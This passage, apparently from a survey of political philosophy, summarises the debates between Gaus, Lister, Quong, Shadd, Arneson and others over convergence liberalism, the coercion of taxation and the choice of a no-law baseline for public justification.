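Gaus replies that tax evasion will rise with the rate, so the state will turn increasingly to the criminal law. He also argues that high taxes close options. A person taxed at 80% can still take paid work if she accepts the tax, but in the same sense she can commit a crime if she accepts the penalty. One objection is that a government wants people to keep earning but wants criminals to stop. Gaus answers that a threat can be coercive even if the person making it hopes the victim will defy it. Germany's 1918 demand for passage for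 its goods across the neutral Netherlands was coercive even if, as some observers believed, Germany wanted a refusal as a pretext for war.

Comparing whole tax systems is harder than comparing two flat rates, as Gaus acknowledges in a note. He cites data on fifteen rich countries from 1974 to 1997. The United States was among the high-tax countries when these were defined by steeply progressive rates and high marginal rates. On a definition based on progressivity and average personal tax rates, the high-tax countries were Belgium, Canada and France. A Millian who wanted to rank these countries by how much their taxes coerce people would first have to decide which features of a tax system matter.

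Bou-Habib challenges both of Gaus's replies to Wilkinson. He cites cross-country studies in which evasion is lower where tax rates are higher, and notes that Norway, Denmark, Sweden and France collect high taxes without draconian enforcement. Countries with honest taxpayers may find it easier to adopt high rates, so these comparisons don't establish that high rates improve compliance. But Bou-Habib claims only that the evidence doesn't show compliance falling at the rates a property-owning democracy would need, which is enough to leave Gaus's prediction unproven.

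To answer the point about closed options, he uses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's argument that enforcing property rights is also coercive. Suppose one man has a town house and a country house, and another man is homeless. If the state transfers the town house to the homeless man, it threatens the owner with punishment if he keeps it, and threatens the homeless man if he tries to seize the country house. If the state leaves ownership alone, it threatens the homeless man if he tries to seize either house, so each policy involves two threats. Similarly, lower taxes remove a restriction on the person who pays, but leave others unable to use the money he keeps.

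Gaus could reply that property rights come earlier in the order of justification, so protecting them doesn't wrong the homeless man the way taking a house wrongs its owner. Bou-Habib grants that people need some sphere of their own. But a property-owning democracy also protects homes and personal belongings, and redistribution gives poorer people larger spheres. The need for separate spheres doesn't determine how large each one should be. Gaus would have to assume that extensive property rights are justified before he could count high taxes as a violation of them.

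A convergence theorist can still defend the tilt without showing that higher taxes are in fact more coercive. It is enough that some people, after moderate idealisation, see them that way and have reason to rank them below the baseline. But other people will think that enforcing rights to large fortunes is more coercive, and a convergence theorist has to count their reasons too. Gaus believes that everyone prefers even laissez-faire property rights to none. If he is right, these objectors can't exclude such rights, however coercive they find them. Millians, though, can exclude redistributive taxes if the baseline for judging taxes already includes property rights. The tilt then depends on what each group would be left with if it rejected the law, and need not reflect a difference in how coercive the two kinds of law are.

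## Lister's objection and the fate of redistribution, 2005 to 2014

Liberals who supported redistribution but opposed perfectionist laws tried to escape Caney's dilemma in two ways. Jonathan Quong argued that only disagreement about the good life stops the state from acting, because disagreement about justice differs in kind. Others kept the unanimity requirement but applied it to whole systems of property, since nearly everyone prefers having such a system to having none. Andrew Lister, a political theorist at Queen's University in Canada, criticised both arguments and proposed a different test.

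### Quong's two kinds of disagreement

In *Disagreement, asymmetry, and liberal legitimacy*, Quong (2005) calls the charge behind the dilemma the asymmetry objection. He replies that people in a foundational disagreement share no premises that could serve as a common standard for settling it, whereas people in a justificatory disagreement share such premises but draw different conclusions from them.

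*The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* (Fowler and Stemplowska 2014) recounts his examples. Mike bases his view of recreational drugs on the word of God, while Sara, an atheist, thinks drug use can't be wrong if it harms nobody else. Their disagreement is foundational because neither accepts the other's standard. Sara also disagrees with Tony about whether the government may force the Catholic Church to ordain women. She appeals to equality of opportunity and he appeals to religious freedom. This disagreement is justificatory because each recognises the other's value but weighs it differently.

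Quong holds that the state may act despite justificatory disagreement, because a vote can settle it and the losers can see that the result rests on values they accept. He also thinks reasonable disagreement about justice is always justificatory, since he counts people as reasonable only if they accept that citizens are free and equal and that society should be a fair system of cooperation. Disagreement about the good life, he thinks, is almost always foundational. On this view, a welfare tax could be legitimate even if many people opposed it, but a subsidy meant to make people more cultivated could not.

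Lister objects that this result depends on the definition of "reasonable". If reasonable people are those willing and able to reason sincerely with others, their disagreements about justice can be foundational too. If they must also accept Quong's list of commitments, the same kind of requirement should apply to their views about the good life. They might all agree, for example, that health and pleasure are valuable, but rank them differently when debating a smoking ban. This would be a justificatory disagreement, so the state could act on a contested ranking, and some perfectionist laws would pass the test of public justification.

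Quong can answer that accepting people as free and equal commits a person to some values of justice, but not to any particular view of a good life. This answer preserves a difference between justice and the good life, but the difference is limited because people share some views about what makes a life go well.

Fowler and Stemplowska ask how much people must share for a disagreement to count as justificatory. If a general commitment to freedom and equality is enough, Sara could lose a vote to someone whose argument rests on a more specific value that she rejects, such as a right to privacy at work, and it is unclear why she should accept the result. If people must share every value in the argument, many disputes about justice are foundational.

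Reasonable people may disagree about property. In *Luck Egalitarianism or Self-Ownership?*, Reynolds revisits the argument between Rawls and Robert Nozick about natural talents. Both philosophers grant that nobody earns their talents. Rawls concludes that society should treat them as a common asset, while Nozick replies that the rest of society didn't earn them either and that people may keep what they gain from their own. Reynolds thinks that a reasonable person could hold or reject either view. Libertarians also take as their default whatever distribution results from just acquisition and voluntary exchange, which lets talented people veto redistribution, whereas egalitarian liberals start from equal shares and so give unlucky people a veto over inequality. If Reynolds is right, Quong can protect redistribution only by defining many libertarians as unreasonable.

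### Ranking whole systems of property

Quong also criticised Gaus's alternative. If everyone had to prefer a principle of justice to all its rivals, he argued, only abstractions such as "all must have their fair share" would pass. But this objection doesn't apply to Gaus's eligible set, because a law in that set only has to be better for everyone than having no law.

Egalitarians can use the same feature to defend redistribution. Lister calls this defence the argument from higher-order unanimity. People disagree about which of several options is best, but all agree that each is better than nothing. Every property system relies on the threat of force against people who take what belongs to others, so a tax that pays for welfare can count as one of the rules that determine who owns what, rather than as a separate intrusion on owners. If everyone prefers each of several property systems to having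 none, all of them are eligible, and a majority may choose an egalitarian one.

In 2010 Lister raised two problems for this defence. He argued that if coercion needs a justification, additional coercion seems to need one too, and that the result depends on which policies people judge together.

### Some coercion or more coercion

Gaus compares each regime only with having no regime. Under what Lister calls the incremental version of the principle, everyone must also prefer a regime to every less coercive one.

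An example with three regimes shows the difference. L is a minimal state that protects property but does not redistribute. W adds a guaranteed minimum income, and E adds taxes that keep wealth roughly equal. As before, 0 means having no regime. Suppose L is the least coercive of the three and E the most, and the public consists of one egalitarian and one libertarian. The table shows how each ranks the options from best to worst, with two versions of the egalitarian.

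| Egalitarian | Libertarian | If each regime must beat only 0 | If each regime must also beat all less coercive ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, W, L, 0 | L, W, 0, E | L and W pass | Only L passes |
| E, W, 0, L | L, W, 0, E | Only W passes | Nothing passes |

In the first row, both people rank L and W above 0, and the libertarian excludes E, so voters could choose the welfare state. They could not choose it under the incremental test, because both people would also have to prefer W to L. The libertarian prefers L and so blocks every move beyond the minimal state.

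The egalitarian in the second row thinks that property rights without welfare are worse than no property rights, because they keep people who own nothing from using resources they need. Compared only with 0, the minimal state now fails and the welfare state is the only regime left. Vetoes therefore favour whoever is more willing to do without any regime, and that isn't always the libertarian.

The incremental test gives a stranger result in this row. L fails because the egalitarian prefers 0, and W fails because the libertarian prefers L. Both people end up with 0, although both prefer W to it. A defender of the test could avoid this by removing L before testing W, since nobody can choose L anyway.

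Lister supports the incremental test by arguing that choosing between some coercion and none is a special case of choosing between more and less. He also compares the test with Rawls's difference principle, which requires each further inequality to help the worst-off, or at least not harm them. It would not be enough to show that they do better under an unequal system than they would in a state of nature.

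Gaus replied in *On two critics of justificatory liberalism*. He thinks that anyone who uses the incremental test confuses showing that a law is acceptable with showing that it is best. He supports this with the case of Alf and Betty, in which Betty may think that Alf's milder law is worse than no law.

Lister answers that the example doesn't count against the incremental test. If Betty prefers no law to the milder one, the milder law fails that test too. If she prefers the milder law to none, Alf can grant that it isn't her favourite. He need only point out that they both accept it, and that the additional coercion must be acceptable to him as well as to her.

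Gaus also points out that people have already taken the coercion into account when they rank a law above having none. This is true of W as a whole, but not of the part of W that goes beyond L, which the libertarian would reject if it were considered separately.

Gaus's own presumption in favour of liberty seems to support Lister here. If a shopkeeper would accept two compulsory closing days a week rather than have no trading laws, her neighbours would still seem to owe her a reason for the second day. But a test that requires a reason for every increase in coercion gives great power to whoever wants the least government. If people measure coercion roughly and class L and W as equally coercive, W does not need to be shown to be better than L. If they measure it more finely and find W slightly more coercive, the libertarian can block it. Lister writes that the finer the measurement, the closer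 "the most libertarian of reasonable citizens comes to being a dictator".

Gaus avoids this result by rejecting the incremental test. But he accepts that many cherished values no longer support as much authority over other people as their adherents want.

### Which policies belong together

A theorist who rejects the incremental test can get the same result by judging policies separately. Suppose people first decide whether to have property rights and then whether to add welfare taxes. Everyone accepts property rights, but the libertarian rejects the taxes because the alternative to property with welfare taxes (W) is now property alone (L) rather than no property rights (0). Redistribution can pass only if it is part of a package with property rights.

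Other laws can pass in the same way. Lister imagines a choice between a narrow law against murder, a broad one that also forbids some abortions, and no law against murder. Everyone prefers either law to none, so a majority could enact the broad one, even if a separate law against abortion would have failed. State support for high culture would also pass if people had to choose between having it with property rights and having neither. An egalitarian liberal might want to treat welfare as part of the property system while judging abortion and culture separately, but Lister thinks it is unprincipled to choose a way of grouping laws for its results.

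Gaus treats two issues as independent only if nobody's view about which proposals are acceptable on one depends on what happens on the other. This rule seems to separate the cases correctly. Nobody reasonably thinks that property rights would be worse than anarchy unless the state also paid for opera, but some people do think that property is unjustified unless the poor have a guaranteed minimum. Lister sees a good reason to defer to people who connect the two issues, because they can't say whether they want property until they know about welfare, while people who see no connection can still rank packages of the two.

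But one such person is enough to make everybody choose between packages. With two policies, each of which the state may adopt or not, there are four combinations and 24 ways to rank them. Lister finds that only 8 of these rankings allow a person to judge each policy separately. Large packages pass easily, because the alternative is to have no rules on any of the subjects they cover.

The rule also gives odd results for redistribution. Lister shows this with a choice among property with welfare taxes (W), property without them (L), and no property (0). If everyone ranks both L and W above 0 but disagrees about which is better, they can all judge property and welfare taxes separately, so the rule separates the issues and the taxes fail. If someone joins who would rather have no property than property without welfare, she can't judge the issues separately, so the rule joins them. W then passes,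 but L fails because she ranks it below 0. If the newcomer would instead rather have no property than property with welfare taxes, the rule again joins the issues, but L passes and W fails. In none of these cases do voters get to choose between L and W, which the argument from higher-order unanimity was supposed to allow.

They do get that choice in the first row of the table, but only because the libertarian would rather have no property than property under E, so he can't judge property separately from redistribution. If he disliked E a little less and ranked it above 0, the rule would separate the issues and he could block W, so becoming less hostile to equality would give him power over welfare policy.

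Lister found that the result also depends on an option that nobody wants, a state without property rights that periodically redistributes whatever people hold. The results above stand if this option is impossible. But if it is possible and everyone ranks it last, people who want welfare taxes alongside property will oppose redistribution without property. They can then no longer judge redistribution separately from property, so the two issues must be decided together, and L and W both pass.

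Lister argues that separating policies makes sense only if the separation reflects how coercive they are. If W is no more coercive than L, as Cohen's example of the two houses suggests, it is arbitrary to require everyone to prefer W to L. If W is much more coercive, welfare taxes shouldn't count as justified merely because property is so valuable. But adding a law doesn't always add coercion. Lister gives the example of a state that forbids assault in public and then also forbids it in the home. The new law stops people from beating their spouses, but it also means that someone who defends the victim no longer commits an assault. David Estlund replied that a ban doesn't generally entitle private people to enforce it. A law against watering lawns, for example, doesn't allow anyone to turn off a neighbour's sprinkler. This reply doesn't refute Lister, who claims only that some laws affect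 how coercive others are.

Reasonable people will therefore disagree about which regime is less coercive, and so which is the default. Lister thinks that the state may still act, because each side can make the same complaint about the other's default. But he argues that the disagreement undermines Gaus's claim that public justification determines which laws people must obey. A libertarian who reasonably regards L as the default would have no duty to obey the laws of W, even if everyone else reasonably thought that W was publicly justified. People would still disagree about which laws they must obey, which a standard of authority is supposed to settle. Lister concludes that public justification can be an ideal to guide decisions but not a condition of a law's authority.

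This conclusion assumes that each person's own judgment about the default determines whether a law binds them. Gaus could deny that and hold that the eligible set depends on the reasons people have, whatever they believe about it. He would then have to say that a law can bind someone because of a baseline they reasonably reject.

### Excluding reasons instead of laws

Lister traces these problems to applying the unanimity test to laws, which he calls the coercion frame in *Public Reason and Political Community* (2013). If a law fails the test, the default is to have no law on the subject. He prefers the reasons-for-decisions frame, which applies the test to the reasons behind a decision. If a reason fails, people leave it out and can still act on the basis of those that remain.

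In the example of the three regimes, the egalitarian might appeal to need and equal opportunity, and the libertarian to personal freedom. If everyone accepts these values as relevant, all of them count. If most people then judge that together they favour W, the state may adopt W even though the libertarian weighs the same values and prefers L. In his review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Vallier notes that on Lister's view the state may impose a law on someone who thinks, on the balance of shared reasons, that it is worse than no law.

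In a note to his review, Vallier suggests that this permission matters more to redistribution than excluding unshared reasons does. He points out that a theory could allow only shared reasons but require them to convince everyone, in which case a libertarian who relied only on shared values could still block W. Lister's theory protects redistribution by requiring only that shared reasons make a plausible case for it.

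Lister accepts that the same standard will allow some perfectionist laws. A ban on smoking could pass, because everyone values health, even though people disagree about how much pleasure a person should give up for it. Abortion rights may also be harder to defend under his frame than under the coercion frame. The review reports that Lister thinks his frame permits the state to legalise same-sex marriage, while the coercion frame probably requires it to abolish legal marriage.

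Excluding reasons can also lead the state to act. Lister had described a case in 2010 in which a follower of Mill opposes laws against hate speech because she thinks very broad freedom of speech is essential to personal autonomy. Other people can reasonably reject her ideal of autonomy, so she must set it aside. If the remaining reasons favour the law because it would reduce the risk of harm to minorities, she has to support a law that she conscientiously opposes. On a convergence view, her ideal could have defeated the law.

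Lister considered letting people use unshared reasons against state action but not for it. He rejected this because of an example from Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates suggests that a city might decline to enforce contracts so that its citizens become less materialistic. Lister thinks that discouraging materialism is not the state's business, even through inaction. A convergence theorist who treats inaction as the default does not require the same justification for it.

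### Civic friendship

Lister defends his frame by appealing to civic friendship. He argues that when citizens base their decisions on reasons everyone can recognise, they act together and have a valuable relationship with one another. They lack this relationship if a law passes only through "an accidental convergence of comprehensive doctrines", meaning that their separate religious and moral outlooks happen to support it.

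Vallier agrees in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that deciding on the basis of shared reasons can help create civic friendship, but he thinks the coercion frame does so better, because religious citizens feel less alienated from politics and from their secular neighbours if they can use their deepest convictions to resist coercion. He also doubts that people can be friends with someone if they force a law on her that she thinks the shared reasons defeat.

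Vallier anticipates the reply that requiring unanimous acceptance leads to classical liberalism and so prevents citizens from pursuing social justice together. He answers that people disagree so deeply about social justice that pursuing it may divide them. He would later argue that a convergence view can justify social insurance.

His argument covers the people who would have to obey a law, but not those who lose its protection. In the town that debated Sunday closing, Ruth would resent a law that defied her religion. If her objection defeats the law, Anna has to live without it because of a belief about the sabbath that she doesn't share. The shop workers who wanted a common day off may not find this friendlier than losing an argument about religious liberty. Both women can complain on grounds of friendship, so Vallier needs a further reason to think that Ruth's complaint is stronger. The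 presumption against interference would provide one, but Lister rejects it as a basis for the test.

Civic friendship may require neither frame. *Does political community require public reason?* (2016) argues that Lister's appeal to civic friendship doesn't show why people should prefer public reason liberalism to a democratic theory without its restrictions on the reasons citizens may use.

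## The anarchy charge and the charge of an arbitrary baseline, 2010 to 2017

Lister assumed that some laws would pass a unanimity test and asked which ones. Other critics doubted that any would pass, or denied that Gaus was entitled to compare laws with having no law. David Enoch and Philip Shadd raised the anarchy objection. Richard Arneson argued that the no-law baseline is arbitrary. His main example, a theory that ends up endorsing the minimal state, also supports the charge of libertarian bias. Steven Wall thought that convergence threatens anarchy because people disagree about the test of public justification itself.

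Quong's best-known case against convergence, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), is about sincerity, not any of these charges. It would apply even if a convergence view justified every law that liberals want, so it doesn't depend on the baseline.

### Two meanings of "controversial"

Enoch (2015), in *Against Public Reason*, calls the citizens of actual democracies a "very varied bunch" and doubts that anyone could justify anything to all of them as they are. A theorist can respond by idealising them. If she requires only that they be reasonable in some thin sense, Enoch thinks they will still disagree about everything, and the result is anarchism again. If she idealises them heavily, she may get agreement, but actual citizens will have to obey laws they reject.

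Vallier's *In Defense of Idealization in Public Reason* (2020) answers the complaint about heavy idealisation by arguing that idealising people need not be disrespectful if the standards of rationality and information rest on their existing commitments. But such standards may leave people's deepest disagreements in place, so a convergence theorist who accepts this answer still has to show that moderate idealisation doesn't lead to anarchy.

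Schultz-Bergin restates that part of Enoch's case as an argument with two premises:

1. Among moderately idealised people, everything is controversial.
2. If everything is controversial, nothing is justifiable.

It follows that nothing is justifiable to moderately idealised people. The argument is valid only if "controversial" means the same thing in both premises, and it could mean either of two things. One is that people disagree about which rule is best. Enoch's claim that everything is controversial is then easy to believe, but it doesn't follow that nothing is justifiable. In Gaus's main example, the four people each had a different favourite law, and two laws were still eligible.

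Alternatively, a rule could be controversial in the sense that at least one person would prefer no rule to that one. One such person is enough to defeat a rule, so if every rule is controversial in this sense, none is justifiable. But Enoch would have to show that, for every possible rule, someone would prefer no rule after moderate idealisation. That is much harder to establish by pointing to ordinary political disagreement, and Schultz-Bergin notes that Enoch offers little further argument.

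Arneson would deny that fully rational people disagree. Gaus answers him in *On the Ins and Outs of Public Reason*, part of a 2011 online exchange at Cato Unbound. If being rational means correctly perceiving the reasons there are, and everyone has the same reasons, then rational people agree by definition. Gaus says that philosophers from Hobbes to Rawls were instead asking how people should live together when they reason as well as they can and still disagree.

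### What a refusal costs

Schultz-Bergin uses his example of three friends choosing a restaurant to show why a strong preference is not yet a defeater. Barry may say that he will only go to a steakhouse, and Aly that she will only go to a new vegan restaurant. In a real argument, either of them could be bluffing. But if Barry really refuses the vegan restaurant, he also gives up an evening with his friends. Schultz-Bergin adds that Barry has no food at home and dislikes eating alone. Once Aly and Chris have settled on a place, Barry has even more reason to join them.

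Another advantage of the Indian restaurant is that the friends no longer have to agree on whether to eat meat, since each can decide when ordering. Schultz-Bergin thinks Gaus's jurisdictional rights, such as private property, work the same way. Such rights also make long-term plans possible, because someone who expects others to take her savings has little reason to save.

The example favours convergence theorists because the friends already want to eat together and the menu offers each of them a full meal, whereas a property system may leave some people with almost nothing to choose from. Schultz-Bergin concedes that if Aly and Barry cared more about getting their way than about each other's company, there might be no restaurant that suits them both.

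Schultz-Bergin adds Dave, who believes that unrelated men and women should not mix in public. He expects Dave to accept freedom of association, since it would let Dave live among people who share his view, and Dave could not impose that view on everyone. But Dave might defeat paid parental leave if the only case for it were that it promotes sexual equality. Schultz-Bergin doubts that this is the only case for it, and thinks that such a policy need not be coercive. Still, the example only supports the claim that some basic rights survive, and leaves open how many of a modern state's laws would.

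In *Moral Equilibria*, published in Cato Unbound, Gaus gives a related reason to expect some agreement. He takes up the economist Peter Boettke's point that most moral rules solve problems every society has, such as who may use what and when to trust a stranger. People agree much more widely that these problems need solving than on how to solve them. Gaus therefore compares a justified morality to a Nash equilibrium, in which each person's action is the best response to everyone else's actions. Good-willed people with different values can each conclude that they should follow a shared rule, provided the others do.

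There may be several such equilibria, and people may rank them differently. Philosophers can help identify which ones are acceptable, but Gaus calls it "hopelessly utopian" to think they can narrow them to one. He therefore expects people in a society with justified rules to disagree about which rule is best, so Enoch can't use that disagreement as evidence that no rules are justified.

### Somebody who wants no state

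In *Why Nothing Is Justified by Justificatory Liberalism*, Shadd (2016) uses the writings of Michael Bakunin, the nineteenth-century Russian anarchist, to construct the kind of person the anarchy objection needs. This Bakuninist wants to replace the state with a free federation of communes. He cares about equality and thinks every child should have equal means of subsistence, education and opportunity. But he believes that a state concentrates power among officials and experts, and that this is the greatest threat to the worst off.

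Shadd argues that the Bakuninist is reasonable by the usual criteria, because the Bakuninist is willing to cooperate with others on fair terms and accepts that reasonable people disagree. The Bakuninist differs from liberals in how he interprets freedom, equality and fairness, which can each be plausibly interpreted in several ways. Because the Bakuninist would rather have no state than a minimal one, Shadd concludes that not even the night-watchman state can pass a unanimity test.

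A theorist could define reasonable people more narrowly to exclude him. Shadd objects that this begs the question, because the theorist would be choosing people who already accept her conclusions. The narrower group would also represent less of the diversity that public justification is meant to address. Gaus would have trouble defending this move, since in Cato Unbound he warns against thinking that, because we must draw a line somewhere, we might as well draw it around our favoured doctrine.

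Shadd directs his argument at Gaus, but also at Rawls and Quong, who can reply that a law needs only the support of reasons that everyone shares, even if some people think those reasons count against it. Shadd answers that officials who offer the Bakuninist the right type of reason haven't thereby given him one he accepts. This is a good objection to calling the law justified to him, but it doesn't refute the weaker standard as an account of when the state may act.

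Shadd also expects idealised people to disagree about particular laws. None of them would oppose climate legislation because of bad science, but some might think another problem more urgent, and others might deny that people can have obligations to future generations. These objections can have different results on Gaus's test, because he asks whether everyone ranks the law above the baseline of having no such law. Someone who thinks another problem should come first may still prefer the climate law to none, but someone who thinks it burdens us for the sake of people we owe nothing may well rank it below having none. Shadd can treat the two objections alike because he asks whether everyone accepts the reasons for coercion.

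Which laws the Bakuninist can defeat depends on what he compares them with. If he compares having a state with having none, he rejects the state and all its laws. But Gaus often tests laws one at a time, and a Bakuninist who has to live under a state might prefer one that forbids murder and restrains its police to one that doesn't, in which case those laws would be eligible. A critic can object that this comparison takes the state for granted, when the state is what most needs justifying. To answer the Bakuninist, a convergence theorist would have to show that the Bakuninist has reason to prefer some state to none.

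The value of coordination may not be enough to show this. It gives the Bakuninist a reason to want common rules, but he thinks federated communes could supply them, and Gaus agrees that customs can coordinate people without laws. A theorist could argue that anyone with adequate information would see that large stateless societies are violent or poor. That might be true, but the case against the Bakuninist would then depend on a disputed empirical claim.

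### The Complete Alien

In Cato Unbound, Gaus considers a more extreme figure, the Complete Alien. The Alien lacks sufficient reason to endorse any of a community's moral rules, and the community lacks sufficient reason to change its rules to suit him. A simple unanimity test would let him defeat every rule, but Gaus denies that he can. Gaus argues that the Alien can veto his own inclusion in the practice and other people's claims to authority over him, but not the others' moral relations with one another.

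So one person who rejects everything doesn't create anarchy for everyone else. He leaves the public, and the rules remain justified to its other members. If he attacks them, Gaus says, they may do what they must to protect themselves. But the rule against unjustified coercion no longer governs their dealings with him, or his with them. Each side acts on its own convictions, and neither has authority over the other. Gaus calls this a form of moral anarchy and a great tragedy. The members can't properly resent the Alien for ignoring reasons he doesn't have, and they can hardly trust him.

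The philosopher Eric Mack objects, in Cato Unbound's *Final Words (for now) on Liberalism, Reason, and Authority* (2011), that Gaus misidentifies the source of the victim's authority. On Mack's reading of Gaus, a victim who wants to justify resisting a nasty act has to appeal to the motives of the person committing it, when it seems more natural to appeal to what he is doing to her. Mack refers readers to Wall's *On justificatory liberalism* (2010), which criticises Gaus's ideal of public justification and defends a "first-person" alternative. This alternative starts from the reasons of the person making a demand, whether or not the person facing it has a reason to accept it. Anarchy would then be less of a threat, because people could be justified in stopping a wrongdoer without justifying it to him. But the same reasoning would allow officials to impose laws on dissenters they believed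 to be mistaken.

People who are only partly outside the community are harder for Gaus to deal with. Quong (2014), in *What is the point of public reason?*, describes Carl, who believes that he may kill infidels and makes no moral demands on them. Gaus might call Carl an Alien, but Quong doubts that Gaus's theory allows this, since the rest of Carl's moral beliefs and practices may be intelligible. The same problem arises in less extreme cases, such as racial or religious discrimination. Carl's conduct violates Gaus's presumption against interference, but if Carl has no reason to accept that presumption, Gaus must explain why it applies to him.

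The Alien's weak position also makes the power of other dissenters look odd. Suppose a community has ten moral rules. An Alien, who has no reason to accept any of them, can defeat none, but someone with reason to accept exactly one is partly a member, and on a strict unanimity test she defeats the other nine. Gaus acknowledges that cases where people regard each other as free and equal but share few rules are more complicated. The Bakuninist may share most of his neighbours' everyday morality and reject only the state, so Gaus can't treat him as an Alien.

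### Arneson's question

In Cato Unbound's *Drawing the Baseline*, Arneson asks what makes a political order acceptable from a person's point of view. People can't each set their own standard, because that would give the pickiest the most influence. One common standard is that the order must be better than having no political order. Arneson thinks this arbitrarily favours anarchy. If people can't all agree on any move away from anarchy, the theory implies that no political order should exist, although many people think having no government would be horrible.

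Arneson makes the same point about the minimal state. Some people are horrified by a state that doesn't enforce duties to give everyone decent opportunities, and others by one that violates property rights to help the disadvantaged. A theorist who concludes from this disagreement that the minimal state is the neutral solution has assumed that inaction is the default unless everyone supports action. Arneson doesn't accuse Gaus of this "crude mistake", but says he is puzzled about how Gaus could find a baseline that isn't arbitrary.

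Gaus replied in Cato Unbound by applying his idea of equilibrium to the baseline. If a rule is below a person's baseline, her best response to other people's moral behaviour is to not share their moral stance. She may go along with the rule out of prudence, or act on her own narrower convictions. Gaus admitted that this "is not even the beginning of an answer".

One difficulty is that following an oppressive rule may also be the best response to it. Suppose every trader in a market pays a weekly fee to the town's oldest family, because customers shun anyone who refuses. All the traders would rather have no fee, but none gains by refusing alone, so paying is an equilibrium. Gaus wants a free equilibrium, in which people endorse the rule and don't merely submit to it. But to endorse the fee, the traders must judge it better than some alternative. If that alternative is having no fee, Gaus is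 again relying on the no-rule baseline without defending it.

### Gaus's example with a different default

In Gaus's example, A and B are the laws that Alf, Betty, Charlie and Doris all rank above having no law. The next table uses the same rankings but makes each of the four laws in turn the default, which stays in place unless everyone prefers something else.

| Default | Laws that everyone prefers to it | Who blocks every change | Laws that the other three all prefer |
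|---|---|---|---|
| No law | A and B | Nobody | |
| A | None | Alf | None |
| B | None | Betty | A |
| C | None | Charlie | A and B |
| D | None | Doris | A and B |

Each law stays in place when it is the default, even C and D, which failed when the default was no law, because each is somebody's first choice. If C is the default, it stays because Charlie likes it best, and Betty and Doris have to live under a law they think is worse than none. A defender of the no-rule baseline can fairly point out that making a law the default protects it however bad others think it is.

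But having no law leads to a different result only because none of the four people ranks it first. A fifth person who did would block every move away from it, just as Charlie blocks every move away from C. The group would then be stuck with whichever of the five options was the default. Anarchy is one case of a general problem with unanimity, under which a default survives if it is anyone's favourite.

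### Defending the no-rule baseline

A convergence theorist could argue that having no rule is a suitable default because almost everyone wants to leave it. This reply from coordination explains why a no-rule baseline need not result in anarchy, but it doesn't show that the baseline is the right one. If the purpose of a default were to make agreement easier, a worse default would work better. In Gaus's example, only two laws are eligible when the default is no law, but all four would be eligible if the default were a tyranny that everybody ranked last.

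Nobody proposes tyranny as the baseline, because falling back on it would wrong people. A theorist who wants the baseline to be having no rule therefore has to explain why falling back on that wrongs nobody, and for this she needs the argument from natural freedom.

Ganghof describes two versions of that argument. On what Gaus calls the Baseline View, a situation without coercion needs no justification, but every departure from it does. On the Rights View, people have a right not to be coerced without justification, however much coercion there already is. Gaus holds the Rights View and complains that some critics have attributed the Baseline View to him. The distinction lets him answer Arneson that having no rule is just the position people are in if nobody has established authority over them, so he doesn't have to think that anarchy is good, or even neutral.

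In Arneson's argument, opponents of the minimal state can respond that people also have a right to decent opportunities, so leaving them without help needs a justification too. Gaus would then have to show that the right against coercion takes priority in a way that everyone has reason to accept. Ganghof similarly complains that Gaus gives reasons for preferring the Rights View but none for thinking the Baseline View unreasonable.

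To support the priority of non-interference, Gaus often uses Stanley Benn's thought experiment about Alan, who is splitting pebbles on a public beach. Alan doesn't owe a passer-by any justification, but if she handcuffs him to make him stop, she owes him one. *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty* objects that this shows, at best, something trivial, namely that if only one moral concern is relevant, there is a presumption in its favour. Non-interference is the only relevant concern here because nobody else has a stake in Alan's pebbles. If he were pouring away the only fresh water next to someone who was thirsty, it would be much less obvious that he owed that person no justification.

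It is also unclear whether natural freedom includes property. Owens (2026), in *Liberty, Equality, Authority*, points out that John Locke's state of natural freedom already contains possessions. If the baseline includes property, a hungry man who picks a farmer's apples interferes with her and has to justify it; if it doesn't, the farmer interferes with him by chasing him off and has to justify that. In both cases people act on their own judgment without a common law, so natural freedom doesn't settle who is interfering until someone adds a view about property, and reasonable people disagree about property. Gaus holds that property needs public justification, so he can't use Locke's version to decide who is interfering before property has been justified.

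### Equality as a rival baseline

Ganghof finds another default in Gaus's earlier work. In *Justificatory Liberalism* Gaus held that inequalities of authority within a law-making institution need conclusive justification. Procedures should be anonymous, so that results don't depend on who casts which vote, and neutral, so that winning is equally easy for either side. John Stuart Mill had proposed giving some citizens extra votes, but Gaus rejected this because the case for it was inconclusive, which left equal votes in place by default.

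Ganghof uses the same argument against Gaus's proposal to make laws harder to pass than to reject. The proposal would violate neutrality, so it too needs a conclusive justification. Gaus justifies it by arguing that wrongly imposing a law is worse than wrongly failing to pass one. Ganghof replies that passing a law may only authorise officials to coerce people later, so mistakenly keeping an old law, such as the 80% tax rate, can be just as bad.

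Gaus also accepts that once an action is shown to harm others, the person who does it must justify being free to continue. If a financial crisis showed that banks with too little capital can greatly harm most citizens, the burden of justification would fall on the opponents of regulation. Ganghof considers a two-stage procedure that makes it hard for legislators to establish harm but easy to regulate once they have. But legislators who feared strict regulation would have a strong incentive to deny the harm. Simple majority votes on both harm and regulation seem at least as reasonable. Since people reasonably disagree about whether to depart from equality, Ganghof concludes that Gaus's premises lead to majority rule by default.

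This is a default for procedures. Ganghof accepts Gaus's presumption against coercion for the sake of argument, so having no law remains the default for laws. But people will disagree about which laws are eligible, and they have to settle the disagreement by voting. If a majority wrongly believes that everyone has reason to accept a law, it can impose that law on someone who has no reason to accept it.

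Majority rule also makes the starting point less important. In Gaus's example, law A beats each of the other laws by three votes to one and beats having no law by four to none, so the group can reach A by majority vote whichever option it starts from. With other rankings, no option may beat all the rest, and the order of voting could then affect the result. Even then, majority rule doesn't guarantee that someone gets the default just because she likes it. But people lose the protection that convergence theorists wanted to give them. If the group had to choose between D and no law, D would win by three votes to one, although Alf would rather have no law.

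By 2011 Gaus had changed his position. He argued that people reasonably disagree about what fairness requires, and that many kinds of democracy are acceptable if they reliably protect basic rights. A society's history settles which one it has. Ganghof doubts that this argument can exclude partly democratic regimes that protect rights equally well. He also doubts that constitutions evolve as customs do. In Germany, all the parties in parliament, which almost the whole electorate had voted for, agreed that the second chamber's veto power should be reduced. Far-reaching reform still failed because the constitution's amendment rules let the states veto changes.

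An equality baseline still needs its own defence. Gaus rejects equality as a basic moral principle and thinks freedom from interference is more fundamental. Someone who trusts experts more than voters might reject both. If every default must be acceptable to everybody, equality may be no easier to defend than natural freedom.

### Disagreement about the test itself

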